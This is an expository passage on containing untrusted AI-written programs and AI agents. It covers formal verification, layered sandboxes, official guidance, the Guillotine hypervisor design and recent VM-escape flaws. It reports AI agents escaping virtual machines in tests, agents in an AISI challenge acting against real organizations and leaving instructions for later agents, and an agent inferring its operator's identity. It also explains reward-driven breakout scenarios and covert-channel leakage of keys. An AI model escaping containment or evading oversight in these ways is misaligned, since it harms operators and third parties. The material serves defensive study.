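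The central result is functional correctness, which means that the C code does what a formal specification describes and nothing else. Further proofs show that a kernel following this specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, and functional correctness extends those guarantees to the C code. On some hardware, another proof extends them to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

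seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. They did find defects in versions without a proof, including those for multiple processor cores and for x86 virtualization. They also found small ones in the unverified parts of verified versions, such as the code that starts the kernel. This record is good evidence that the proofs prevent the errors they cover. It also suggests that the remaining errors will be in the parts left out.

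seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those parts. They include the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of startup code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. For one part of the reasoning about virtual memory, the developers had to identify the necessary conditions themselves, and the proof checker can't tell whether they missed any. The confidentiality proof omits timing, and Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, describes work on that gap as still under way.

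seL4's proofs assume that any device with direct access to memory is either absent or well behaved. This matters especially for the matrix evaluator because a GPU is such a device, so anyone using one with seL4 would also have to verify the GPU's driver.

Coverage also depends on the processor. This table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with a later announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*:

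| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except a shortcut for common messages | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the same shortcut | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

An operator with an ordinary x86 server can run seL4, but without the proofs of integrity and confidentiality. On more than one core, the proof of functional correctness does not apply either.

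### Programs that carry their own proofs

Another approach is to prove something about the candidate. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it is safe to run:

1. The evaluator publishes a safety policy, which defines the memory a program may use and the conditions it must meet when it returns.
2. The supplier derives a logical formula from the candidate's machine code. Each instruction that reads memory, for example, adds the requirement that its address is one the policy allows. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
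3. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The evaluator derives the formula again from the code it received, checks the proof, and runs the program without any further checks.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The evaluator has to trust only its policy and the proof checker, so the supplier can be anyone, including an AI. If somebody alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program is safe too.

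The approach also avoids the emulator's slowness. Necula's main example was a hand-optimized routine that summed a list of numbers while sharing memory with a program written in another language. In an earlier trial with network traffic filters, checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran inside the kernel at full speed.

### RockSalt and VeriWasm

Few programs come with a proof, and the verifier in Wahbe and colleagues' masking system can check programs without one. A single proof that such a verifier is correct covers every program it accepts.

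Google used this kind of verifier in Native Client, a system for running machine code in Chrome, but early versions had bugs that attackers could have exploited. Participants in a Google contest found some of them. *RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) describes a replacement verifier with a core that was proved correct. The verifier ensures that a program reads and writes only its own memory, executes only its own code, makes no system calls, and communicates with the browser only through approved entry points.

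The proof needed a mathematical model of x86 instructions. The team tried to prove that no sequence of bytes could represent two different instructions in this model, and the failed attempt revealed that they had copied one bit incorrectly from Intel's tables.

RockSalt checks about a million instructions a second. An earlier proved verifier for Arm processors took 2.5 hours to check a program of 300 instructions. RockSalt's final program has only 80 lines of C. The slide presentation *Verified Software Based Fault Isolation* describes it as "(mostly) proven correct" because the team translated part of it into C by hand.

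Google began phasing out Native Client in 2017 in favor of WebAssembly, as *The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead* (2018) notes. WebAssembly is harder to check after compilation because compilers move or remove safety checks to make programs faster. A bug in one such optimization in the WebAssembly compiler Lucet allowed hostile code to escape the sandbox.

Johnson, Thien and colleagues (2021) presented VeriWasm in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"). VeriWasm checks the machine code that Lucet produces by analyzing each function and tracking properties of the value in every register. For example, when an instruction truncates a register to 32 bits, VeriWasm marks the register as bounded. It accepts a later memory read that uses the register only if the mark is still valid and the instruction adds the register to the sandbox's true starting address. Similar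 rules cover writes, the stack, global variables and jumps.

Johnson and colleagues proved that this method never accepts an unsafe program, assuming the software that decodes the machine code is correct. They tested VeriWasm on 103 programs from the cloud company Fastly, which also deployed it. Proving the compiler correct would have been much more work. They cite CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proof took six person-years and 100,000 lines. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) applied automatic tools to this kind of proof.

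None of these verifiers proves that a candidate gives the right answer. A matrix routine can pass VeriWasm, stay inside its own memory and still multiply incorrectly, because the proof covers only isolation. Proof-carrying code could in principle also guarantee a correct result if the policy required one, but every new candidate would then need its own, harder proof.

### Provably safe systems and the cost of proofs

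In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof-carrying code to advanced AI and the machines it might control. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible or find a valid proof of a false statement. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as they kept control of the specification and the proof checker. The checker can be tiny, and they cite one with 300 lines of Python. Hardware would run only programs with valid proofs.

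They also argue that proof is the only reliable basis for safety. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

This is sound for a mathematical model of a computer but less helpful in practice. Even the 65,536-byte array has 2<sup>524,288</sup> possible contents, too many to check one by one, and a short proof exists only if the designers have made the machine simple. A real computer can also fail in ways that its model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this and list hardware with proved behavior and reliable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

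In 2023 they identified writing the code and proving it correct as the hard steps, and expected AI to make both routine. Progress on proofs has been fast. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* used a theorem from seL4, which human experts had proved in three steps, to show why existing language models struggled with such work. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, could write the complete proof of a whole lemma (an intermediate result). The agent did better than systems designed specifically for proving.

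*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates what seL4's proofs would cost at current prices. They involve about 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals, and an existing AI prover spends an average of $12.60 on each problem:

70,000 × $12.60 ≈ $0.9 million

140,000 × $12.60 ≈ $1.8 million

This is $40,000 to $80,000 for each of the original 22 person-years of expert work. The estimate uses a price from other problems and assumes the AI would succeed at every goal. It also leaves out the work of deciding what to prove.

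People still do much of that work. *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation* (2026) presents a proof about isolating compartments. The researchers developed the technique and the main argument themselves, then used Claude Opus for supporting results about computer arithmetic and for cases that mirrored ones they had already proved.

When proofs take less work to produce, it is more realistic to verify a sandbox again after every change, or to ask for a proof with each candidate. The other objections to this approach remain.

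### Speed, useful data and the right specification

Compiling a candidate program and checking the compiled code avoids most of the slowdown of an emulator. Engineers can also prove the compiler correct. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents an engine that compiles programs while they run, with a proof that extends to the machine code.

The matrix evaluator has a more basic problem, because it has to measure how fast the candidate runs on a real GPU. An emulator can show that the answers are correct, but its timings are a poor guide to speed on the hardware, so the candidate eventually has to run outside the emulator. An emulator that imitated the GPU closely, as QEMU imitates whole computers, would be far larger than the simple machine in the proof.

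A useful program also needs input and output. Some participants in online discussions of AI safety have argued that even a very capable AI is easier to confine than most people suppose. One proposal is to remove its access to clocks, networks and random numbers, and to give it only data that reveals nothing about our world, such as the rules of Go. The AI would then have no evidence about its surroundings, and occasional hardware errors, being random, would teach it nothing. Another participant proposed a virtual machine of about 1,000 lines of C, small enough to prove secure.

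Others replied that an AI meant to cure cancer would need to know chemistry and biology, and that competition would push its owners to give it more information. They also doubted that errors reveal nothing, since a single flipped bit can reveal something about how the machine stores numbers.

The proposal suits a matrix routine well because the routine needs only numbers. A coding agent needs files, tools and often a network, each of which requires an instruction that reaches outside the emulated machine. The proof then has to cover whatever that instruction allows. Even for the matrix routine, the proof does not extend beyond the array, so the candidate can still cause harm if the evaluator mishandles the output it reads from there.

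Making proofs easier to produce helps least with the objection about the specification. Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four stages: finding out what a community needs, expressing those needs formally, modeling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They considered only the last stage purely mathematical.

The second stage is easy to get wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest it would be quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a program that logs in with a stolen password satisfies that specification. seL4's developers still test their verified kernel, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended.

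The sandbox around the matrix routine is simple to specify because every write just has to stay inside the array. The routine itself is harder to specify. Computers round the results of most calculations with fractions, so a proof that the routine is correct has to state how much error is acceptable. If that limit is too loose, an AI could write a valid proof for a routine that gains speed by cutting precision. Many of the flagged submissions in SOL-ExecBench gained speed this way.

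## The case for assuming that the boundary will fail

Even seL4 and the small emulator depend on parts that no proof covers, and the other designs depend on more such parts. Some engineers therefore plan for the candidate program to escape, and design the system so that the program gains little by escaping.

Keeping a password off a machine protects the password from every attack on that machine, including attacks that use flaws nobody knows about. Fixing a kernel bug stops only the attacks that use that bug, and only after somebody has found it. Operators can list what is inside a sandbox and what it connects to, even though they can't list all its flaws.

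### The 2016 survey of AGI containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) argues for assuming that the boundary will fail when the program inside it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most subjects. Researchers learn whether an AI is dangerous by testing it, but the test is unsafe if the AI can find new security flaws and has a reason to tamper with its surroundings.

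Their example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players had already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its score field can hold. An AI might find the same bugs. If the software that reports the score to the AI can hold larger numbers, the AI could get an even higher score by breaking out of the emulated game console and onto the server. It could do this without being hostile to people, because crossing each boundary would raise its score.

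Babcock and colleagues reviewed safe programming languages, disconnected computers, operating-system sandboxes such as Capsicum, and virtual machines, and judged none sufficient alone. They proposed nesting these defenses, so that a program must break the inner layers before it can attack an outer one. Software in the outer layers would look for signs of a break, which would give developers time to stop the test.

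Some routes skip layers, however. The matrix evaluator has to read the candidate's output, so a bug in the code that reads it could let the candidate take over the evaluator from inside any number of nested virtual machines. Babcock and colleagues considered such routes more urgent to defend because they reduce the effective number of layers.

### Two layers with a shared flaw

Suppose a candidate gets through one layer in 1 of 100 attempts, and through a second layer also in 1 of 100. If the two layers fail independently, both fail together in

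1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of attempts. Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from a single flaw that defeats both, and that this flaw appears in 1 of 200 attempts. The layers then fail together in at least 1 of 200 attempts, or 50 of 10,000, which is at least 50 times as often. The second layer has only about halved the failure rate of the first.

More layers of the same kind barely help. If c is the chance that the shared flaw appears, and q is the chance that a layer fails when it doesn't, then n layers all fail with probability

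c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

Here c is 0.005 and q is also about 0.005. Two layers give 0.005025, and a hundred layers still give 0.005.

A program search makes the difference larger because it tries many candidates. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one joint failure is about 10% if the rate is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, but more than 99% if it is 1 in 200. These rates are only illustrations, and real attempts aren't independent. A search keeps what worked and builds on it, which makes shared flaws worse.

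When one container runs inside another, both share a kernel, so a single kernel bug can defeat both. Putting the container in a virtual machine avoids this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses this setup when it measures whether agents can break out of containers.

Firecracker's outer jail helps protect against bugs in Firecracker's own code, but the host kernel that enforces the jail also contains KVM, so a serious bug in KVM could defeat both the virtual machine and the jail.

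A credential can also be a shared flaw. Two machines may run different operating systems on different processors, but if they have the same administrator password, a candidate that reads it on one can log in to the other without exploiting a vulnerability.

### Limiting what a breach can reach

Credentials are usually kept outside the sandbox. The candidate sends a request without a password to a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, and the proxy adds the password if the operator allows the request. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists such a proxy as one of the five layers around Docker's microVMs. When a user signs in to Claude from inside one of these microVMs, the login token stays on the host, according to the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*. While it runs, the candidate can still misuse the proxy, but it can't take the token and use it later.

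It is worth removing identifying details from a sandbox as well as passwords. In another test, AISI asked an agent to explore a sandbox whose only network connections were to internal proxies for language models. The agent used details such as the names in network settings and security certificates to identify AISI, and to work out the operator's full name and how part of the institute's cloud systems was set up.

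Limiting how long a candidate program can run protects availability and gives the program less time to search for a way out. Making credentials expire limits how long a stolen copy can be used, but neither measure does much against an attack that takes a second.

Closing the network stops a candidate from sending out what it has read and from reaching other machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 inside virtual machines, with internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations, and one agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic and found no resulting real-world harm.

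Running each candidate in its own disposable sandbox keeps its changes from affecting the next test. Babcock and colleagues add that a program must never be able to rewrite firmware, the software stored inside a device, because those changes would survive erasing the disk. Changes can also outlast a sandbox that has open network access. In AISI's incident, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents in fresh sandboxes found and used them.

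Separate physical machines remove the largest shared parts because they have no common kernel, hypervisor or processor cache. The matrix evaluator could send its inputs to a second computer with a GPU, receive the output, and compare it with reference answers kept only on the first. Timing the candidate is harder, because a clock on the evaluator's machine also measures network delay, and the candidate could tamper with one on the GPU machine if it breaks out.

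Disconnecting the second computer from every network, known as air-gapping, goes further but is still incomplete. According to Babcock and colleagues, developers may add unofficial connections to get around the inconvenience, and a computer gives off radio signals that a program can vary on purpose. An air gap also doesn't make the test results any more trustworthy.

### Guidance from AISI, NVIDIA and the NCSC

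Official advice now takes much of this view for granted. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025, accompanies Inspect, the institute's free software for testing AI models. Its sandboxing protocol rates isolation separately on three scales: which tools the model can use, how well the host is protected, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. A test may need strong isolation on one scale and weak isolation on another. The July 2026 runs combined a virtual machine with an open network. The toolkit offers containers for ordinary tests and full virtual machines for high-risk ones.

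Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the agent never shares an environment with the program that tests it. AISI noted that a future agent might attack Inspect through the output those commands return, which is one of the routes that skip layers.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) covers coding agents on programmers' computers. NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

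- The agent can connect only to known, approved places on the network.
- It can't write files outside its working folder.
- It can't change configuration files anywhere, even in that folder, and the user can't approve an exception.

The last rule exists because other programs often read those files and run commands from them outside the sandbox. An agent that edits one can therefore act later with the user's full rights, without breaking any boundary. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the rules because the agent's own software can no longer monitor a command once it starts another program.

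NVIDIA only recommends a separate kernel, such as a microVM provides, along with keeping secrets out of the sandbox and clearing it regularly. For a coding agent misled by hostile text, it ranks limits on what the agent can reach above a stronger boundary around it. That order makes less sense for a service that runs strangers' programs side by side, because a bug in the shared kernel exposes every customer.

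Governments have given similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organizations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access. In August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the AI model running locally. A similar scale for computing ends with dedicated hardware.

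The NCSC also counts every credential an agent can use as part of its "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. Operators should be able to halt an agent immediately, which may require cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as stopping its process. For the riskiest work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with the necessary tools already downloaded.

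### Guillotine's separate processors

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) is the most thorough design of this kind, and it redesigns the processor, memory, network connections and hypervisor together. It is meant to contain a dangerous AI model, but the same separation could contain a program that the model wrote.

An ordinary processor runs the guest and the hypervisor on the same cores, and traces of the hypervisor's work in shared caches can leak to the guest. Guillotine has model cores and hypervisor cores, each kind with its own memory. No wires connect a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so the design doesn't need the second set of page tables that isolates an ordinary virtual machine. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect it, clear its caches or turn it off.

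Model cores can't contact a GPU, disk or network card directly. A request takes this route:

1. The model writes the request into a small region of memory that both kinds of core can reach, and signals a hypervisor core. The hardware limits how often it can signal, so it can't swamp the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor core checks whether the model holds a capability for that device and whether the request is reasonable.
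3. If so, the hypervisor core operates the device itself, puts the result in the shared region and signals back.

Physical measures back up the electronic ones. Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its approved devices |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | The model loses all devices, but staff can still examine its memory |
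| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so staff must replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines |

Any three of seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it. A model that had won over four of them still couldn't free itself or stop the other three from shutting it down. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

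The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, saw enforcement as Guillotine's appeal, noting that many proposed AI safety policies lack robust technical means of enforcement. But nobody has yet shown the design working at scale, and Mickens and colleagues call their discussion speculative. They also leave open how to detect misbehavior, although the detector is part of the trusted computing base. If it misses an attack, the isolation level does not change unless the administrators notice the attack themselves.

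### Slower work, more code and false confidence

All this protection makes the sandbox less useful. Babcock and colleagues call a measure light if it takes no more effort than adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the work, and heavy if it severely limits what the AI can do, such as by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They expected competitive projects to reject heavy measures, and argued for finding the best protection that developers would use. Guillotine has some heavy features. For example, its model cores can't create new executable code, so a coding agent would have to run the programs it compiles somewhere else.

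Asking a person to approve risky actions has a cost too. NVIDIA warns that users who see many requests start approving them without reading.

Added code can also be a new way in. Before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July 2026, they got through a proxy that was supposed to give them software packages without opening the wider network, as Beardslee relates in *In AI, No One Can Hear the Sandbox Scream*. The arithmetic of layering assumes that an attacker must defeat every layer. If defeating either of two components is enough, and each fails independently in 1 of 100 attempts, the combined rate is

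1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199,

or almost twice the rate for one. A proxy may still be better than an open network, but it is worth adding only if it is simple and a breach of it leads nowhere important.

Operators' false confidence in a sandbox is harder to measure. AISI had accepted open internet access when models were less capable, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. An operator may also wrongly assume that the network is off. According to AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation, Inspect's default container has no network access, but a custom configuration replaces the default entirely, so the container can reach the internet unless the new file repeats the line that turns the network off. An operator can catch this by trying to connect from inside the sandbox before each series of tests, and the NCSC recommends checking configurations regularly.

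## Whether the code and hardware under the sandbox hold

An operator can test whether a sandbox's network is off, but no similar test can show that the host's kernel and processor have no exploitable flaws. Supporters of microVMs and formal proofs think engineers can make this trusted computing base sound enough to rely on, but engineers who plan for breaches doubt it. Much of the evidence about the software dates from 2026, when AI systems helped find some of the flaws.

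### Five sandboxes on one server

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-generated code. Three use microVMs, each built on a different hypervisor: Arrakis on Cloud Hypervisor, E2B on Firecracker, and Microsandbox on libkrun. The other two are gVisor and Daytona, which runs containers with runc.

They ran all five on the same physical Linux server with default settings and measured how each sandbox uses the host's kernel, what it reveals about the host, and whether an operator can add further defenses. They also checked public records for each engine's published flaws, how quickly fixes reach users, and the use of fuzzing (testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs).

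The heavy workload was a Python program that loaded two data-analysis libraries, run 100 times. The second column below shows how many different system calls the software around the program made to the host's kernel:

| Product | Different host system calls | Host details leaked in 28 probes | Flaws published in two years | Of these, possible escapes | Time since last engine update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
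| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Over 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted (Firecracker) | 13 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 399 days |
| Microsandbox (libkrun) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Updates every 1 to 3 months |
| gVisor | 41 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 days |
| Daytona (runc) | 62 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Current |

The container exposed details of the server, including its processor model, total memory, kernel version and disk serial numbers. These details help a candidate choose a flaw to exploit that fits the machine, though they don't let it escape by themselves. Unlike typical container products, Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual system-call filter and prevents operators from adding several other defenses. Some of its poor results therefore come from that mode rather than from containers in general.

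Delays in patching had little to do with the kind of sandbox. The engines' developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and the long delays were in products built on those engines. Arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, through 12 newer releases, though fixes for the two serious flaws had been available for only about 90 days and 7 days. E2B's self-hosted version had gone at least 44 days without a fix for a serious Firecracker flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not tell which version E2B's own cloud service used.

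gVisor's developers work in the opposite order. They had released fixes for its four most recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws received public identifiers. Operators who updated regularly had protection before most people knew there was a problem.

The comparison assumes a single operator running untrusted code on their own server. It leaves out side channels and attacks between customers, and gives no overall ranking.

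### Reachable code and exploitable code

Allowing fewer system calls gives an attacker fewer places to look for a bug, but the number of calls doesn't indicate how many bugs those places contain. Firecracker's filter allowed only 55 system calls, the fewest that Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured, yet both of Firecracker's recent flaws could have affected the host.

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in Firecracker's virtual-device code that could let a guest with administrator rights make Firecracker write outside the intended memory. This might crash Firecracker or possibly run the guest's code on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer, Firecracker's second line of defense, that could make it overwrite the wrong files on the host. As of May 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a guest using either flaw to take full control of a host.

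Reachable code may also be harmless. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether a program inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws. It reached 12 in Arrakis, 11 in both Daytona and Microsandbox, 7 in E2B, and 5 in gVisor. The count doesn't separate the guest's kernel from the host's. A microVM scored worse than a container, although a program in a microVM mostly reaches its own guest kernel and a program in a container reaches the host's.

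System calls also differ in how much kernel code they can reach. A hypervisor starts its guest through a single kind of call to KVM, and that call leads to well over 100,000 lines of kernel code, but a count of system calls treats it the same as a request for the time.

A lack of published flaws is hard to interpret too. libkrun had none, but it had no public fuzzing or independent security study, so perhaps few people had looked. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, but their automatic checks confirmed only that they compiled. One of the programs covered the disk code that contained the hypervisor's first published flaw that could let a guest escape, but someone found that flaw by auditing the code by hand.

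### Sixteen years in KVM

In July 2026 the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw in KVM that had gone unnoticed for about 16 years. According to The Hacker News (2026), a guest could use it to corrupt the host kernel's records of the guest's memory. Kim's published code only crashes the host, but he says an unreleased version takes control of it. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid him $250,000.

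The flaw was in the code for page-table shadowing, the older alternative to two-stage translation. KVM could reuse a record for a purpose it didn't fit, and later use memory that KVM had already released. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* describes the fix as one added line that makes KVM check a second property before it reuses a record.

Most virtual machines never run this code, but nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another) brings it back into use. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the code received little review because the feature is optional. Arnold (2026) explains in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that the flaw affected every Ubuntu release, but only where the host allowed nested virtualization, so operators could protect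 themselves by turning it off.

Arrakis enabled this feature by default. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had noticed this two months earlier, without knowing about Kim's discovery, and warned that the feature exposed much more kernel code. Their measurements couldn't reveal the flaw Kim found, but they pointed to the feature that made it reachable.

### An AI agent against a virtual machine

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits asked an AI agent to break out of an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine on a developer's Linux computer. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

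Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* counts three escapes, although the first attempt, which used Januscape, only crashed the host. After the tester updated the kernel, the agent escaped through flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux, including one that developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem. The tester then rebuilt QEMU from the newest source code, and the agent escaped after about 12 hours of work, using several previously unreported flaws.

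The same agent did not escape from Firecracker, but it crashed the machine through kernel flaws that already had fixes, so Firecracker preserved integrity but not availability. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time.

The test involved one computer and one tester. The tester had switched off the kernel's protections against hardware leaks, but that doesn't explain the escapes, because the agent found those leaks too unreliable to use. It matters more that the agent started outside the guest and logged in to it, so it had a chance to examine the host's software directly, while a candidate that starts inside has to infer those details. The agent could also download code and research papers, whereas a matrix routine normally gets a short time limit and no network.

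A March 2026 benchmark from the University of Oxford and AISI, described in Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, tested whether AI agents could escape containers in 18 scenarios. The agents could escape through known misconfigurations and published flaws, but they discovered no new ones.

### PwnEscape and Firecracker

Vercel, a cloud company, offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break its sandbox. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM and treats the microVM as the security boundary.

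Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found a flaw, later called PwnEscape, that let a guest read small pieces of the host's memory. He demonstrated the leak on Vercel's production systems. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that his team also took full control of a host from inside a Firecracker guest on their own lab machines.

The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker or KVM. One part of Linux could change a packet after another part had checked it. Gerke, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, traces the flaw to a Linux version from 2008.

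In the lab, Yibelo ran Firecracker with full administrator rights and without the jailer, which is not how operators should run it. AWS said the flaw did not affect its own services. It is unclear how much the jailer would have helped, since the same kernel enforces its restrictions.

Firecracker's builders argued that a hypervisor mostly depends on frequently used kernel code, where bugs are rarer. Januscape fits that argument, since it persisted in code that few systems ran. PwnEscape fits it less well because networking is among the most heavily used parts of Linux, although the combination of packet settings that caused the fault was unusual.

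### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In a June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence for a practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

If models mainly exploit known flaws, operators can remove much of the danger by installing updates quickly, and a product that has kept the same hypervisor for a year is the obvious weak point. If models also find new flaws, even a fully updated host may be vulnerable.

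Trail of Bits' second escape was a problem of the first kind, but its third escape and PwnEscape both depended on new flaws. According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, the PwnEscape researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found the flaw in three days with less than $700 of model use. They directed the work and checked the results themselves. Both cases came after Epoch AI's review and suggest that models now help find flaws too, though neither shows how long the same experts would have needed without AI.

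Defenders can use the same models, and attackers can no longer exploit a flaw once it is fixed. In July 2026 Krell predicted that automated analysis would uncover more 10- and 15-year-old bugs over the next 12 to 18 months. PwnEscape, a bug about 18 years old, became public three months later. The number of such discoveries so far can't show whether developers are clearing out a limited stock of old bugs or whether the stock is very large.

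### Lampson's confinement problem

A kernel with no bugs would still run on hardware that programs share. Butler Lampson described the resulting difficulty in 1973, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives private data to a service program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to anyone else. Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which it might:

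- **Storage channels:** the program writes the data somewhere that another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program hides the data in something it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels:** the program uses an effect that nobody intended for communication, such as the load it puts on the computer. It can alternate between heavy and light work while another program measures how fast its own work goes.

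Page tables and file permissions can close storage channels, but they can't close a legitimate channel, because the program needs it, and they don't apply to covert channels. Lampson suggested that a supervisor could disguise a program's effect on the system, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. If that used too many resources, the customer could accept some leakage and limit its rate.

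A covert channel needs one program that deliberately sends data and another that receives it. A candidate program that has read a key could send it to a cooperating program elsewhere on the machine. Side channels rely on similar effects, but the program that leaks the data does so unintentionally.

### A 256-bit key in five seconds

Suppose a candidate sends 100 signals a second through a covert channel, each representing 0 or 1, and other activity on the machine randomly reverses 10% of them. The receiver doesn't know which signals are wrong, so the sender has to include extra signals for error correction. Information theory gives the greatest number of reliable bits that each signal can carry, where p is the error rate:

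C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.332 − 0.137 = 0.531 bits. At 100 signals a second the channel carries about 53 bits a second, and a 256-bit encryption key takes

256 ÷ 53.1 ≈ 4.8 seconds.

A real sender would need somewhat longer, because practical error correction doesn't quite reach this limit.

Adding noise does little to protect the key. If the error rate rises to 40%, the capacity falls to about 2.9 bits a second, but the key still gets through in about 88 seconds. Capacity reaches zero only at 50%, when the received signals carry no information about what was sent. Limiting capacity protects large amounts of data better. Even at 53 bits a second, a gigabyte would take almost five years to send.

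### How speculation leaves traces in a cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program can tell whether a piece of data is in the cache by timing how long the read takes.

Processors also save time through speculative execution. When a program reaches a condition, such as a check that an index is within a list's bounds, the processor may not yet have the values it needs to evaluate it. It predicts the outcome and starts running the instructions that would follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards their results and continues along the correct path.

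The processor restores the registers and memory, but the data that the discarded instructions fetched stays in the cache. Suppose those instructions read a secret bit and then fetched item A if the bit was 0 or item B if it was 1. The fetched item is now faster to read than the other, so anyone who can measure the difference learns the bit.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of flaws based on this effect. One, Meltdown, let an ordinary program speculatively read the kernel's memory, because affected processors, most of them Intel's, used the data before enforcing the rule against reading it. Operating system developers responded by removing most of the kernel from programs' page tables, and Intel changed its later processors.

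Spectre is harder to fix because the processor may be working as designed. An attacker influences its predictions so that another program's own code speculatively handles a secret in a way that leaves a trace. Every instruction may be correct, and a proof about the results of instructions remains true, but the secret leaks through a property that the proof doesn't describe. (Most emulators don't reproduce these timings either.)

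### Leaks between virtual machines

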